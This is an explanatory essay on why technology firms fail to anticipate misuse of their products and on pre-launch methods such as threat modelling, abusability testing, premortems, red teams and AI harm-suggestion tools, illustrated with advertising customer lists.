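Apple planned for stalking by strangers but largely overlooked stalking by partners. Facebook deleted ethnic categories from its ad menu but left ordinary interests that advertisers could use for the same purpose. People usually explain such lapses by saying either that nobody at the firm imagined the harm or that somebody knew of it and the firm did nothing.

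The remedy depends on why the firm failed to act. A firm that didn't imagine the harm needs better ways of looking for it, and a specific warning should help a good deal. If the firm already knew, another warning will do little, and it needs a reason to act, such as a fine or an employee who can stop a launch. The most useful evidence for telling the two apart is therefore what the firm did after someone warned it.

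### Failures of imagination

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argue in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that AI researchers and designers miss harms because of what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called "failures of imagination", when people picture the future in too little detail to recognise what is coming. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had begun to ask authors to describe "potential nefarious uses" of their work, and the three read these statements in 35 papers.

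Many authors treated benefits to companies or governments as benefits in general. They thought of harm as war or mass disaster, which leaves out harms such as a woman never being shown a job ad. Some considered theoretical work exempt. Others assumed that any harm would come later, from a careless engineer or a malicious user. One team wrote that a failure of its method might confuse engineers but would have no ethical consequences.

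The statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because Boyarskaya and colleagues don't say how often each attitude appeared, and an author who wants a paper accepted has a reason not to mention the dangers of the work.

Firms often fail to foresee misuse because their teams test only the intended use. In 2016, Facebook defended letting advertisers exclude ethnic groups by describing an advertiser comparing English and Spanish campaigns. A tester who tried that would have found nothing wrong. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, quote a technology worker who thinks firms need people to ask how somebody could abuse a product, because inventors tend to "only look at the positive".

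Teams can also overlook people unlike themselves, especially those who never use the product. An academic may suffer from a bad score on Rate My Professors without ever visiting the site, and a woman may be tracked with an AirTag that someone else bought and hid in her car. Technical teams are often uniform. Of the 27 AI engineers in one study, 26 were men. A more varied team would probably think of more harms, but none of the studies here compares varied teams with uniform ones. A firm can also ask people outside it who know about the harm. Advocates for victims of domestic violence knew about hidden trackers years before Apple sold one.

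Other abuse appears only at scale. If a new feature seriously harmed one user in 100,000 (an invented figure), a trial on 100,000 people would produce one case on average and have a 37% chance of producing none. Releasing the feature to two billion people would harm about 20,000. Some harms also arise only from the behaviour of many users. YouTube's software learned to group home videos of children because many people with a sexual interest in children had watched them, so a trial with a few hundred ordinary viewers would not have revealed the problem.

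### Not looking

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities, choosing people whose research could lead to products for the public. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had seen some from their own research. None looked for them as a regular part of a project, and four said they spent no time on it.

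One researcher released a prototype online, expecting few visitors. People sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave, and the researcher spent nights fixing it.

The interviewees lacked a method for anticipating harm, and universities reward them for publishing quickly. Some relied on their university's ethics board, although US rules prevent such boards from reviewing a study's effects on society at large. Others thought good intentions made harm unlikely. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar habit in research on how people use computers, where papers often discuss preventing misuse only superficially.

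People sometimes fail to anticipate misuse even when they have reason to expect it. Do and colleagues describe a scientist whose work on image software made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people. The scientist had not anticipated this, yet also said it was "kind of why they were funding us". Another scientist's supervisor turned down an idea because people could use it to cause harm, which suggests that a short conversation is sometimes enough to stop a potentially harmful project.

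These people are academics, so the findings apply only loosely to firms, though all of them had worked in or with industry. Merton listed ignorance and the pull of an immediate goal as separate causes, but the findings show that they overlap, because somebody with a deadline and no reason to look for unintended consequences will stay ignorant.

### Firms count benefits daily

A firm learns within days whether a new feature makes money by giving it to a random group of users and comparing their clicks or spending with everyone else's. Harm usually appears later, often outside the firm's systems, and the firm may even record it as a gain. For example, when a retired man clicks on an ad for a fake trading club, the ad system counts the click as a success.

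Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, show how this affects arguments inside firms. (Sanna Ali is not the Ali who studied ad delivery.) They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One had been an intern at a company that depended on engagement. A rise in engagement was enough to justify a feature there, but to slow the spread of harmful content, his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by letting it spread. He never saw evidence that strong.

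Managers' own rewards also favor revenue over preventing misuse. An ethics employee told Metcalf and colleagues that companies reward staff for revenue, launches and clicks. Meta made this priority explicit by limiting how much revenue its advertiser-vetting team could cost the company.

Firms could also set numerical targets for reducing harm. A trust and safety worker in the study by Ali, Christin and colleagues said it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had made fairness one of the company's main targets. But it is hard to choose the number. When one interviewee recommended software that tests for bias, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say. The Justice Department eventually set such targets for Meta's housing ads, but they left loopholes.

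### Harm as somebody else's job

Engineers build large software systems from parts, so that each team can work on its own part without understanding the others. This saves time, and some studies have found that such software is easier to repair. Dividing the work this way also lets each team assume that another will deal with the harm.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed the 27 engineers mentioned earlier, who worked in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most agreed that AI could do harm, but held someone earlier or later in the chain responsible. People who built general-purpose tools, near the start of the chain, were especially likely to do this. One compared the work to building machines that make pipe, which the buyer then turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."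 An engineer who built translation demos said the client was ultimately responsible. If the client's engineers reasoned the same way, they could hold the people who built the demo responsible.

A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence clients said that colleagues who dealt with customers were a "buffer", which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company had organised the work so that he didn't need to know about them.

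*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who can put things right when AI does harm, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records make it difficult to find out where a failure happened or who could fix it. Within a single company, too, it can become impossible to identify anyone who is answerable when several teams and levels of management share responsibility, according to *No One to Blame* (2026).

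The trade in phone locations fits this pattern closely. When an advertising kit in an app shares a phone's location, the app's developer can say the kit's maker disclosed the sharing, the maker can say the user gave the app permission, and the exchange that passes the location on can cite its rule against keeping data. All three statements may be true. The kit's maker could prevent much of the harm by turning off location sharing, though it would lose some income, so the regulator might start with the maker.

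Split responsibility is a weaker excuse for Meta, which owns the ad tools, the auction and the apps. Widder and Nafus make a similar distinction, since their argument mainly concerns firms other than the few that build and run everything themselves. Meta's teams may still not have known how their tools combined, as Faizullabhoy and Korolova suspected when they found that the tools leaked personal data. But Meta has managers above all those teams, while no one is in charge of the whole location trade.

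### Staff who cannot stop a launch

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, many technology firms hired people to look for harm. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who did this work, most of them in formal roles, at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The companies had usually grown very large before they discussed ethics, and by then they discussed it in terms of avoiding risk to the company. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it.

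That reasoning protects the public only when harm to users also threatens the firm. It also encourages firms to prepare for a repeat of the last scandal. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies study one another's public failures, and so tend to miss the same risks. They also compare the way firms decide how much legal, financial or reputational risk to accept with the "normalization of deviance" that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found at NASA before the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers and managers there followed their risk procedures and gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. Unlike NASA, technology firms had no agreed definition of an intolerable loss.

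The ethics staff who spoke to Ali, Christin and colleagues met little open hostility. Product teams said they wanted to help, then said they had to launch. Many teams asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when it could do little but delay them. One former employee said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team against a product launch. Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected that, if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to become a whistleblower without protection.

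Ethics staff adapted by avoiding the word "ethics". One told engineers that she was there to help them make a better product. This approach should work on a face filter that fails on dark skin, since fixing it pleases customers. It is much less likely to work on a scam ad that earns money or a feed that keeps people scrolling, because the firm rewards those results.

A director at a large technology company defended the usual practice of letting product teams review their own work. He said he had never consulted the company's fairness team because it was too small to audit every product, and each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He has a point about the team's size, but he also said that ethical problems "rarely surface" at his company, even though academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. Delegated reviews work only if somebody checks for what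 they miss, and this becomes a bigger problem when firms automate the reviews.

The people in these studies may be unusually frustrated. Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements, which could bias the sample in either direction. But a survey they cite supports the interviewees' complaints, with 80% of people who audit algorithms saying they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

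Privacy staff have stronger legal backing than ethics staff, because privacy laws require firms to employ some of them. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), the legal scholar Ari Waldman used nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation to study why products still collected so much data. He found most of the privacy staff he met sincere, but argues that management weakens their work by defining privacy narrowly. Executives treat it mainly as telling people what a product collects and letting them choose. Compliance then becomes paper trails, checkboxes and reports partly filled in by outside vendors, while engineers on small teams learn to think of privacy as somebody else's responsibility.

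A firm can miss the misuse of an advertising kit even when every answer on its review form is true. The form could include questions on whether the user allowed the app to use their location and whether the kit's documentation disclosed the sharing, and the truthful answer to both would be yes. Neither question covers whether a person who wanted a weather forecast expected a data broker to track them to their home.

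Executives told Waldman that data brings better targeting and more investment, and that too much privacy would make products slower and less fun. His interviewer in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* partly disagreed with his book, and considers many privacy laws and company programmes good overall. Waldman and his interviewer may both be right, because Waldman shows that privacy staff often lose arguments, but nobody can observe the products their firms would have built without them.

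### What has changed since 2019

Much of this evidence is several years old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) updates it with a review of 161 studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, of people who build or oversee AI in companies. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They read all the studies without help from generative AI and sorted the findings into themes.

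Researchers have found progress in how developers deal with fairness. Before about 2022, many developers had never thought about fairness in their own work, or tested for it only after a public complaint. Studies since 2023 describe regular testing, dedicated jobs and software that teams use routinely. Some firms count documenting a model's performance towards employees' targets, which has motivated staff to keep doing it. The best evidence of greater awareness comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, because most other comparisons involve different people.

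Firms also involve outsiders more, for example by asking users to try to make a system fail. They usually do this only after designers have settled the main features.

More than 120 of the 161 papers describe a lack of organisational support, an obstacle reported in 2025 as it was in 2019. Ethics teams have too few people and too little time, and start-ups struggle more than large companies. More than 120 papers also report gaps in knowledge, another long-standing obstacle. For example, some developers try to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which fails for the same reason that Facebook's Special Ad Audiences failed.

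Staff at large firms now know more about potential misuse but still lack the time and authority to act. This suggests that failure to imagine misuse is not the main problem at these firms today. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, greater awareness should have helped more.

Practitioners say that advice can change a product's direction if it comes while the product is still an idea, and that teams use tools that fit into their existing work more than general principles. They also say that customer demand can persuade managers to pay for safety work. Regulation has a particularly strong influence, and firms sometimes start hiring and writing policies before a law takes effect. Privacy, where the law is oldest and strictest, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. But Deng and colleagues warn that firms may respond with committees and documents that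 leave the product unchanged.

The studies can show that a company now tests its models for bias, but they hardly ever show whether fewer people suffer as a result, which is a large gap in this literature. Two-thirds of them rely on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. The reviewers left out studies of general software work, so an ad menu like the one Facebook offered in 2016 would mostly fall outside their scope. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though they are frank about the industry's failings.

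### Which explanation fits which harm?

The harms in earlier sections differ a good deal on this test.

| Harm | What the firm knew | What it did after a warning | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic ad categories | Apparently nothing, since nobody was checking | Removed them | Nobody imagined it |
| Stalking with AirTags | That strangers might do it | Improved alerts in stages, but took three years to bring automatic ones to Android | Imagination for partners, neglect for Android users |
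| Housing ads that exclude people by race | That discrimination broke its rules | Promised a fix, then approved similar ads a year later | Possibly imagination before October 2016, neglect afterwards |
| Ranking that favours angry posts | By 2019, that such posts contained more misinformation | Cut the angry face's weight in stages, to zero in September 2020 | Imagination in 2018, slow action afterwards |
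| Skewed delivery of housing ads | By 2019, the published experiments | Changed delivery after the 2022 settlement | Neglect from 2019 |
| Scam ads | That they and other banned ads brought in up to a tenth of revenue | Disbanded a team that had halved banned ads from China | Neglect |
| Location data from ad auctions | That few technical controls stopped losing bidders from keeping it | Mostly relied on rules | Split responsibility |

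Imagination explains how several of these harms began. It explains very little of how long they lasted.

The cost of the remedy seems to matter a lot. Facebook lost almost nothing by deleting antisemitic categories that hardly any advertiser used, whereas verifying every advertiser would cost Meta billions. Cost does not explain every delay, though. Facebook's users were just as active after the angry reaction stopped counting in post rankings, so the company could have made that change earlier without reducing activity, but it learned this only by running the test.

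A quick fix after a newspaper story may also reflect embarrassment more than new knowledge, so private warnings are better evidence. Facebook quickly fixed a leak in Audience Insights that Faizullabhoy and Korolova had reported privately, but it closed their report on ads aimed at a single clinic without fixing the problem. Both warnings came from the same researchers and were equally specific. The most likely explanation is that Facebook saw leaked data as a security flaw but precise targeting as its product.

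A firm can know exactly what a feature allows and still not class it as a harm. Neither explanation quite covers this, and more imagination would not have helped. Facebook needed someone whose job was to ask what a feature could do to people when it worked as intended.

The table can't show how often firms fail, because it contains only failures. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, so their successes are mostly invisible. Meta appears often partly because whistleblowers and reporters have published so many of its documents, and other advertising companies may have known just as much.

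### What firms say in reply

Firms can reasonably argue that stopping misuse also hurts honest people. Honest advertisers can look suspicious, as Weis, the former Facebook employee, pointed out about customer lists. A firm that blocks everything suspicious will shut out small businesses that depend on its ads, and those businesses may have no practical way to appeal.

The defence is strongest when a firm has to judge individuals on uncertain evidence. Even then, the firm has to balance the risk of punishing honest users sensibly against the risk of missing abusers, and Meta's 95% threshold for banning suspected fraudsters is hard to defend as such a balance. The defence hardly applies to "Jew hater", a category that no honest advertiser needed. It also can't justify failing to look for misuse, because a firm that hasn't measured the harm from misuse can't weigh it against the harm to honest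 users.

Firms can also point out that attackers adapt, as when an advertiser who loses a targeting option switches to a proxy. But a defence that attackers will eventually get around can still protect people in the meantime, as Meta's crackdown on banned ads from China did until Meta ended it. Adaptation is a reason to keep a team in place and to expect it to need new methods.

Firms' most candid explanation may be competition. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a firm that follows rules that don't yet exist puts itself "at a disadvantage". The disadvantage that leads one company to hold back is also a reason for governments to bind all of them at once. Meta's call for TikTok and YouTube to adopt its new limits for teenagers rests on much the same argument.

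## How can a firm look for misuse before launch, and do the methods work?

A firm can list who might abuse a product and how, or it can try abusing the product before outsiders do. There is fair evidence that these methods help people think of more harms, but hardly any that they lead to fewer people getting hurt.

Customer lists are a good test of these methods because researchers have spent years finding the lists' flaws. Suppose a platform is a few weeks from letting advertisers upload customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers for the first time, as Facebook did in 2012.

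### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means listing, before launch, who might attack or abuse a system, how, and what would stop them. Adam Shostack, a security expert formerly at Microsoft, reduces it to four questions. What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job?

The hard part is thinking of what can go wrong. In 1999 two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, wrote a memory aid for this called STRIDE. A team using it draws a diagram of how data moves through the product, in this case from the shop's computer to the matching software and then to the screen that shows the shop how many people matched. The team then checks each part of the diagram for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE.

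| Threat | Meaning | With customer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be somebody else | A fraudster logs in to a shop's ad account |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder adds names to the shop's list |
| Repudiation | Doing something and being able to deny it | An advertiser denies uploading a list of patients |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to people who shouldn't see it | The number of matches gives away a fact about one person |
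| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Somebody uploads huge lists until the matching software stops |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | An agency hired for one campaign can open all the shop's lists |

An engineer who carefully considered STRIDE's information disclosure category might have caught the leak of phone numbers. But a landlord who uploads a list of white people to target with ads logs in as himself, changes nobody's data and has every permission he needs. None of STRIDE's six categories covers this misuse, because STRIDE was designed for attacks by intruders and the landlord is a paying customer.

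Researchers at KU Leuven published LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, in 2011. The name stands for linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Linking means connecting two pieces of data about the same person, such as an email address and a phone number, as the phone number attack did. Non-repudiation, meaning that someone can't deny an action, is a threat in LINDDUN, while in STRIDE the threat is its absence. A bank wants proof that a customer ordered a transfer, but somebody who visited a clinic may need to be able to deny it. With customer lists, a team would probably write most under unawareness, since the people on a list don't know that the shop uploaded their details and so can't object.

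In a 2015 study, Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen measured how well 57 master's students in computer science used STRIDE. The students worked in teams and found fewer than two valid threats an hour. About four in five of the threats they listed were real, but they overlooked around two-thirds of the threats they should have found.

Professionals probably do better than students. Still, if one team finds only a third of the threats, it is worth paying a second team to work separately. If teams overlooked threats independently, two would together find 56% and three would find 70%. Teams with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the real gain is smaller, though a second team with a different background should add more.

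### Starting from the abuser

Unlike STRIDE, which starts from a diagram of the system, other methods start from a person with a motive. Software designers have long written "use cases", short accounts of how somebody uses a product to get something done. In 1999 the computer scientists John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed also writing "abuse cases", which describe a harmful use in the same way, including the abuser's goals, skills and resources.

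An abuse case for customer lists might describe a man whose former partner has moved away and cut off contact. He has her email address, $10 and no technical skill, and he wants her to see a message that only he could have written. The platform lets him upload a list of addresses to target, and the team has to work out what would stop him. A minimum list size of 20 won't, because he can add 19 addresses whose owners will never see the ad. The team has to set a minimum for the number of people the ad actually reaches.

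Security engineers usually picture an attacker as a stranger who breaks in, which fits domestic abuse poorly. Slupska's *Security Through Care* (2021) adapts Shostack's questions to abusive partners, so the team begins by mapping the features an abuser could exploit, such as location tracking. Slupska also notes that guides on digital self-defence, though useful, risk giving more work to survivors who already have plenty to cope with, which is an argument for addressing abuse in the design. IBM's *Mitigating malicious intent with MISUSE threat modelling* describes a similar method for finding how perpetrators might manipulate technology built with good intentions.

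There is some experimental evidence on abuse cases, and it is unfavorable. Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre (2009) compared a close relative, the misuse case diagram, with the attack tree, which starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Students found more threats with attack trees. They liked the two methods about equally, and how much a student liked a method was unrelated to how well they did with it. People's reports that a method helped them may therefore be weak evidence that it works.

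### Abusability testing

Abusability testing means testing a product for ways to harm people with functions that work as designed. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the FTC, made the case for it in a January 2019 conference talk, *Abusability Testing* (Soltani, 2019). He wants companies to pay as much attention to abuse as to security, according to SoS-VO's *Security Isn't Enough. Silicon Valley Needs 'Abusability' Testing*. The idea seems to have more than one originator, since Web Directions, which runs events for designers, credits it to the designer Dan Brown.

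REPHRAIN's *Trust and Abusability Toolkit* distinguishes abusability testing, which looks at how people use a system's features for harm, from ordinary security testing, which looks for outsiders who push a system beyond its authorised purpose. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, told a security conference in August 2019 that the "vast, vast majority" of the human harm from technology comes from abuse, which he defined as "the technically correct use" of products (Logic's *Hacking Security*). He gave no figures there, but most of the harms that advertisers have done with targeting tools fit his definition.

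In abusability testing, a tester picks a feature, acts as someone who wants to hurt a particular person or group, and tries to do so with an ordinary account. HackerNoon's *What Is Abusability Testing and Why Is It Necessary* adds that the team should prioritize vulnerable people whom designers usually treat as "edge cases". ProPublica's reporters were doing abusability testing when they bought housing ads that excluded Black users, as was Korolova when she used ads to find out a friend's age.

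### Consequence scanning

All these methods apply only to harms caused by an abuser, but many harms arise without one. Facebook's feed, for example, began to favour angry posts in 2018 without anyone attacking it.

In 2019 Doteveryone, a British think tank that has since closed, published a method called consequence scanning. A product team and some colleagues from outside it meet for about an hour to discuss a feature's intended and unintended consequences, which good ones they want to focus on, and which bad ones they want to reduce. They then sort the consequences by whether the team can act on them, influence someone else, or only monitor them.

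Somebody on the team might point out that a betting site will use customer lists to win back people who have given up gambling. The site isn't attacking anything, and the platform would see it as a good customer. The team could refuse customer lists for gambling ads, but it could only try to influence what a betting site does with its own emails.

The weakness of these toolkits is that nobody tries anything out, so the answers depend on who takes part. Ramulu (2024), writing about the makers of security and privacy software, calls the toolkits promising but says it's unclear whether people use them effectively. These makers tend to deal with side effects piecemeal, after users complain.

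Scenario writing has similar aims and is becoming more popular. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, found 59 papers from the past decade that used stories about the future to explore a new technology. About two appeared each year up to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. The researchers identified five purposes for the scenarios, including anticipating threats and risks.

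### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for projects of any kind and described it for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out, and the leader uses the result to improve the plan. In one military project, a man who had hardly spoken until then said on his turn that the software would not run fast enough on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved this but had been reluctant to mention it.

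For the platform, the leader might say that it is two years after launch and customer lists have been front-page news for a week, then ask what the story was.

Klein's article popularized the claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Others have copied the claim. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), for example, recommends the premortem to software developers and also describes the 30% as a gain in correctness.

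According to Collins in *The premortem*, the 1989 study found only that people who imagined an event had certainly happened listed about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. If a team lists ten reasons after ordinary reflection, this result suggests it would list about thirteen in a premortem, and the extra three could all be worthless.

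Later experiments give a better idea of what a premortem is good for.

| Experiment | People | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veinott and colleagues (2010) | 178 students | Assessed a plan for a flu lockdown in one of five ways | The premortem cut confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons |
| Gallop and Bischoff (2016) | 101 programme managers and engineers | Looked for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo | Premortem teams found more good risks than brainstorming teams |
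| Keysor and colleagues (2020) | 53 students | Judged a university's plan after a possible security breach | The premortem cut confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task |
| Gandhi (2021) | 2,345 people recruited online | Predicted sports results or set personal goals | Less overconfidence, but more blame on outside causes |

The torpedo experiment is the most useful for judging misuse because a panel of senior academics checked the answers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks, which the panel scored for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted only if it scored above 70 on both. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also see whether teams had spotted risks that the original planners had missed. Collins reports that the premortem teams did so more often. *How to Catch a Black Swan*,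 a thesis on the same experiment, points out that if nobody identifies a risk, the project accepts it without anyone having decided to.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a large effect on confidence, but the value of that effect is harder to judge, because a team that loses confidence in a sound plan is no better off. The paper also compared another 43 students working alone or in groups and found no difference. A small firm therefore probably loses little by asking people to write their reasons separately and send them in.

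In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) found that people who imagined failure tended to attribute it to things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than people who did other exercises. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Her participants were mostly predicting basketball and football scores, which is very different from launching a product. But a platform's team could easily blame hackers, hostile journalists and irresponsible advertisers, and leave out its own decision to accept lists of 20 people. The leader can guard against this by asking what the firm did, or failed to do, that made each imagined cause of failure possible.

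### Red teams, bounties and staged release

A red team plays the attacker, trying to defeat a firm's safeguards while colleagues try to maintain them. The practice comes from military exercises. Members should have a goal, such as finding a stranger's phone number, and be free to choose how to reach it. Abusability testing checks for misuse the firm has already thought of, while a good red team finds new kinds, often by combining features. Most of the privacy attacks on Facebook's ad tools worked by combining features.

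Outsiders in effect did this work for Facebook without pay. Speicher, Venkatadri, Faizullabhoy and Korolova all used the tools as an advertiser would, and together they found most of the known weaknesses in customer lists. So the approach works when skilled people use it. It is unclear how often firms' own red teams succeed, since firms seldom publish what those teams find or what happens next. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, a body for people who police online platforms, recommends red teams and risk assessments for new features, but says the goal isn't to prevent all harm.

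A bounty is a payment to outsiders who report a problem. Firms first offered bounties for security bugs. In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook started paying for reports of apps that passed on users' data. In 2021 Twitter held a contest for evidence of bias in its image-cropping software, and gave first prize to an entry showing that it favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. By then Twitter had largely stopped using the software. Bounties usually come after launch because outsiders can't test what a firm hasn't released, although a firm could invite a few outsiders to test a system earlier. These testers would need realistic accounts, unlike the empty test accounts to which Facebook once limited researchers.

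The kinds of reports a firm pays for also matter. Facebook paid for the report of leaked data but not the one about ads aimed at a single clinic.

Staged release means launching to a small group first, watching for problems, and widening access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2, a program that generates text, by publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. At the end, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Either the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared or the caution helped, but we can't tell which from this case.

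A small trial can easily miss rare abuse. Suppose that one advertiser in 1,000 would misuse customer lists. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, the number of advertisers needed is roughly:

**advertisers needed ≈ 3 ÷ (share who would abuse the feature × chance of noticing when they do)**

That comes to 3,000 if the platform notices every case, and 15,000 if it notices one in five. The formula also assumes that abusers join the trial at the same rate as everyone else. In practice, platforms often start with large, trusted clients, who are the least likely to cause trouble, and scammers have good reason to wait. A staged release is therefore more useful for limiting the damage from a mistake than for finding the mistake.

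### Customer lists, worked through

Put together, the methods might give the team a table like this one.

| Who | What they would do | Cheapest safeguard | Test that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord or employer | Upload people of one race or sex | Refuse lists for housing, job and credit ads | Submit a job ad with a list of women, with and without the right label. Does it run? |
| Abusive former partner | Aim an ad at one person | Require at least 1,000 active people in the audience | Build a list in which only one test account is active. Does the ad reach it? |
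| Somebody after a phone number | Compare the totals for similar lists | Show no totals | Upload two lists that differ by one person. Does anything on the screen change? |
| Scammer | Upload past victims and ask for people like them | Check the advertiser's identity before the first upload | Open an account for an invented business. Can it upload a list? |
| Betting site or lender | Upload people who are trying to stop, or who are in debt | Refuse lists for gambling and loan ads | Put a test account on a betting site's list. Does it see the ad? |
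| Data broker | Upload people it has never dealt with | Tell people which businesses have uploaded them, and let them object | Upload a colleague who has agreed to it. Can she find out who did it and stop it? |
| Political campaign | Discourage the other side's voters | Publish each political ad with its audience | Ask an outsider to find a test ad and say whom it was for |

The last column matters most. Anyone can tick off a reminder to "consider discrimination," but whether a job ad runs is a specific result that someone has to explain before launch.

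Some of these safeguards barely affect the platform but considerably burden honest advertisers. With a minimum of 1,000 people, a shop with 300 customers can't use the feature. Hiding totals would annoy advertisers, as Facebook found. The team might reasonably choose a lower minimum and add random noise to the totals, but it would do so knowing the trade-offs and could record its reasons.

### What happened with real lists

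Nobody outside the platforms can count how often advertisers have abused customer lists, because the lists are private and platforms don't report on them. Most public evidence comes from researchers who tested whether an abuse would work, so the comparison is more with weaknesses that existed than with harm people suffered.

On that basis the table does quite well. Researchers showed that the first three abuses in it worked on Facebook. In September 2025, 13 years after the launch, Meta began to block some lists of vulnerable people, presumably because advertisers were uploading them.

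The methods would not all have found the same problems. STRIDE would probably have found the leak through the totals but none of the other problems. LINDDUN should have found the leak too, and also that people don't know somebody has uploaded their details. Finding the single-race audience would have taken a method that treats the customer as a possible abuser, such as abuse cases or abusability testing, and a tester could have confirmed the problem within an afternoon. Consequence scanning seems the most likely to have caught the problem with the betting site, provided that somebody taking part knew about gambling.

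All seven rows of the table describe outsiders, which is a serious gap because Facebook itself matched advertisers' lists against phone numbers that some people had given only to secure their accounts. A team asked to name possible abusers is unlikely to name its own employer. LINDDUN has a heading for this kind of problem, non-compliance, and a privacy lawyer working through it might have asked what people were told when they gave their numbers.

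Anyone who draws up such a table now knows which misuses occurred, and Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight give reason not to assume that a team in 2012 would have written the same seven rows. By then, Korolova's work had provided precedents for the leak through totals and the one-person ad, and discrimination in housing ads went back decades. The cases of the broker and the discouraged voters would have been harder to foresee.

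### AI tools that suggest harms

Since 2023 researchers have built several tools that use language models to help people think of harms. AHA! takes a description of a planned AI system and combines the people the system might affect with the ways it might misbehave. It then asks crowd workers and a language model to complete a short story for each combination. Its makers examined 4,113 harms from five scenarios and found that people and the model together produced a more varied set than either alone.

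BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, then summarises and sorts them. In a test, 15 computer science researchers listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than when they relied on memory or searched the web. Farsight works inside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. It shows news of past incidents that resemble what the user is building, and suggests uses, people affected and harms for the user to edit. In a study with 42 people, those who had used Farsight were better afterwards at identifying harms by themselves. This is a stronger result than listing more harms while using a tool, because it means they had learned something.

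In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) describe the newest of these tools, which uses records they collected of 2,034 incidents involving AI or automation. When a user describes a product, the software compares it with each incident on features such as the technology, the field and the kind of user, and shows the five most relevant incidents. A language model then writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the product and suggests what to do about it. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that only compared wording returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

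In one of the evaluation's two parts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which program had found the more relevant incident, and preferred RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 examples from which RiskLens learned what counts as relevant, so the result partly shows that RiskLens learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which makes the result more credible, though someone outside the project would have been a better judge.

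In the other part, 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities the researchers asked about, including completeness and rigour. Nobody else rated the plans, and there was no comparison group. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who spends up to two hours on a plan will probably like the second draft better, with or without RiskLens.

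A tool built on past incidents would have shown the customer list team no cases involving customer lists, because in 2012 there were none. A firm that copies the feature today could learn a lot from such a tool. CASMI, a Northwestern University centre that also advises starting with past failures, warns that a team won't always find a past case that resembles its own product.

### Does a longer list prevent more harm?

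A harm on a list hurts just as many people as one that nobody thought of, unless somebody acts. The steps multiply:

**harms prevented = harms found × share the firm acts on × share of fixes that work**

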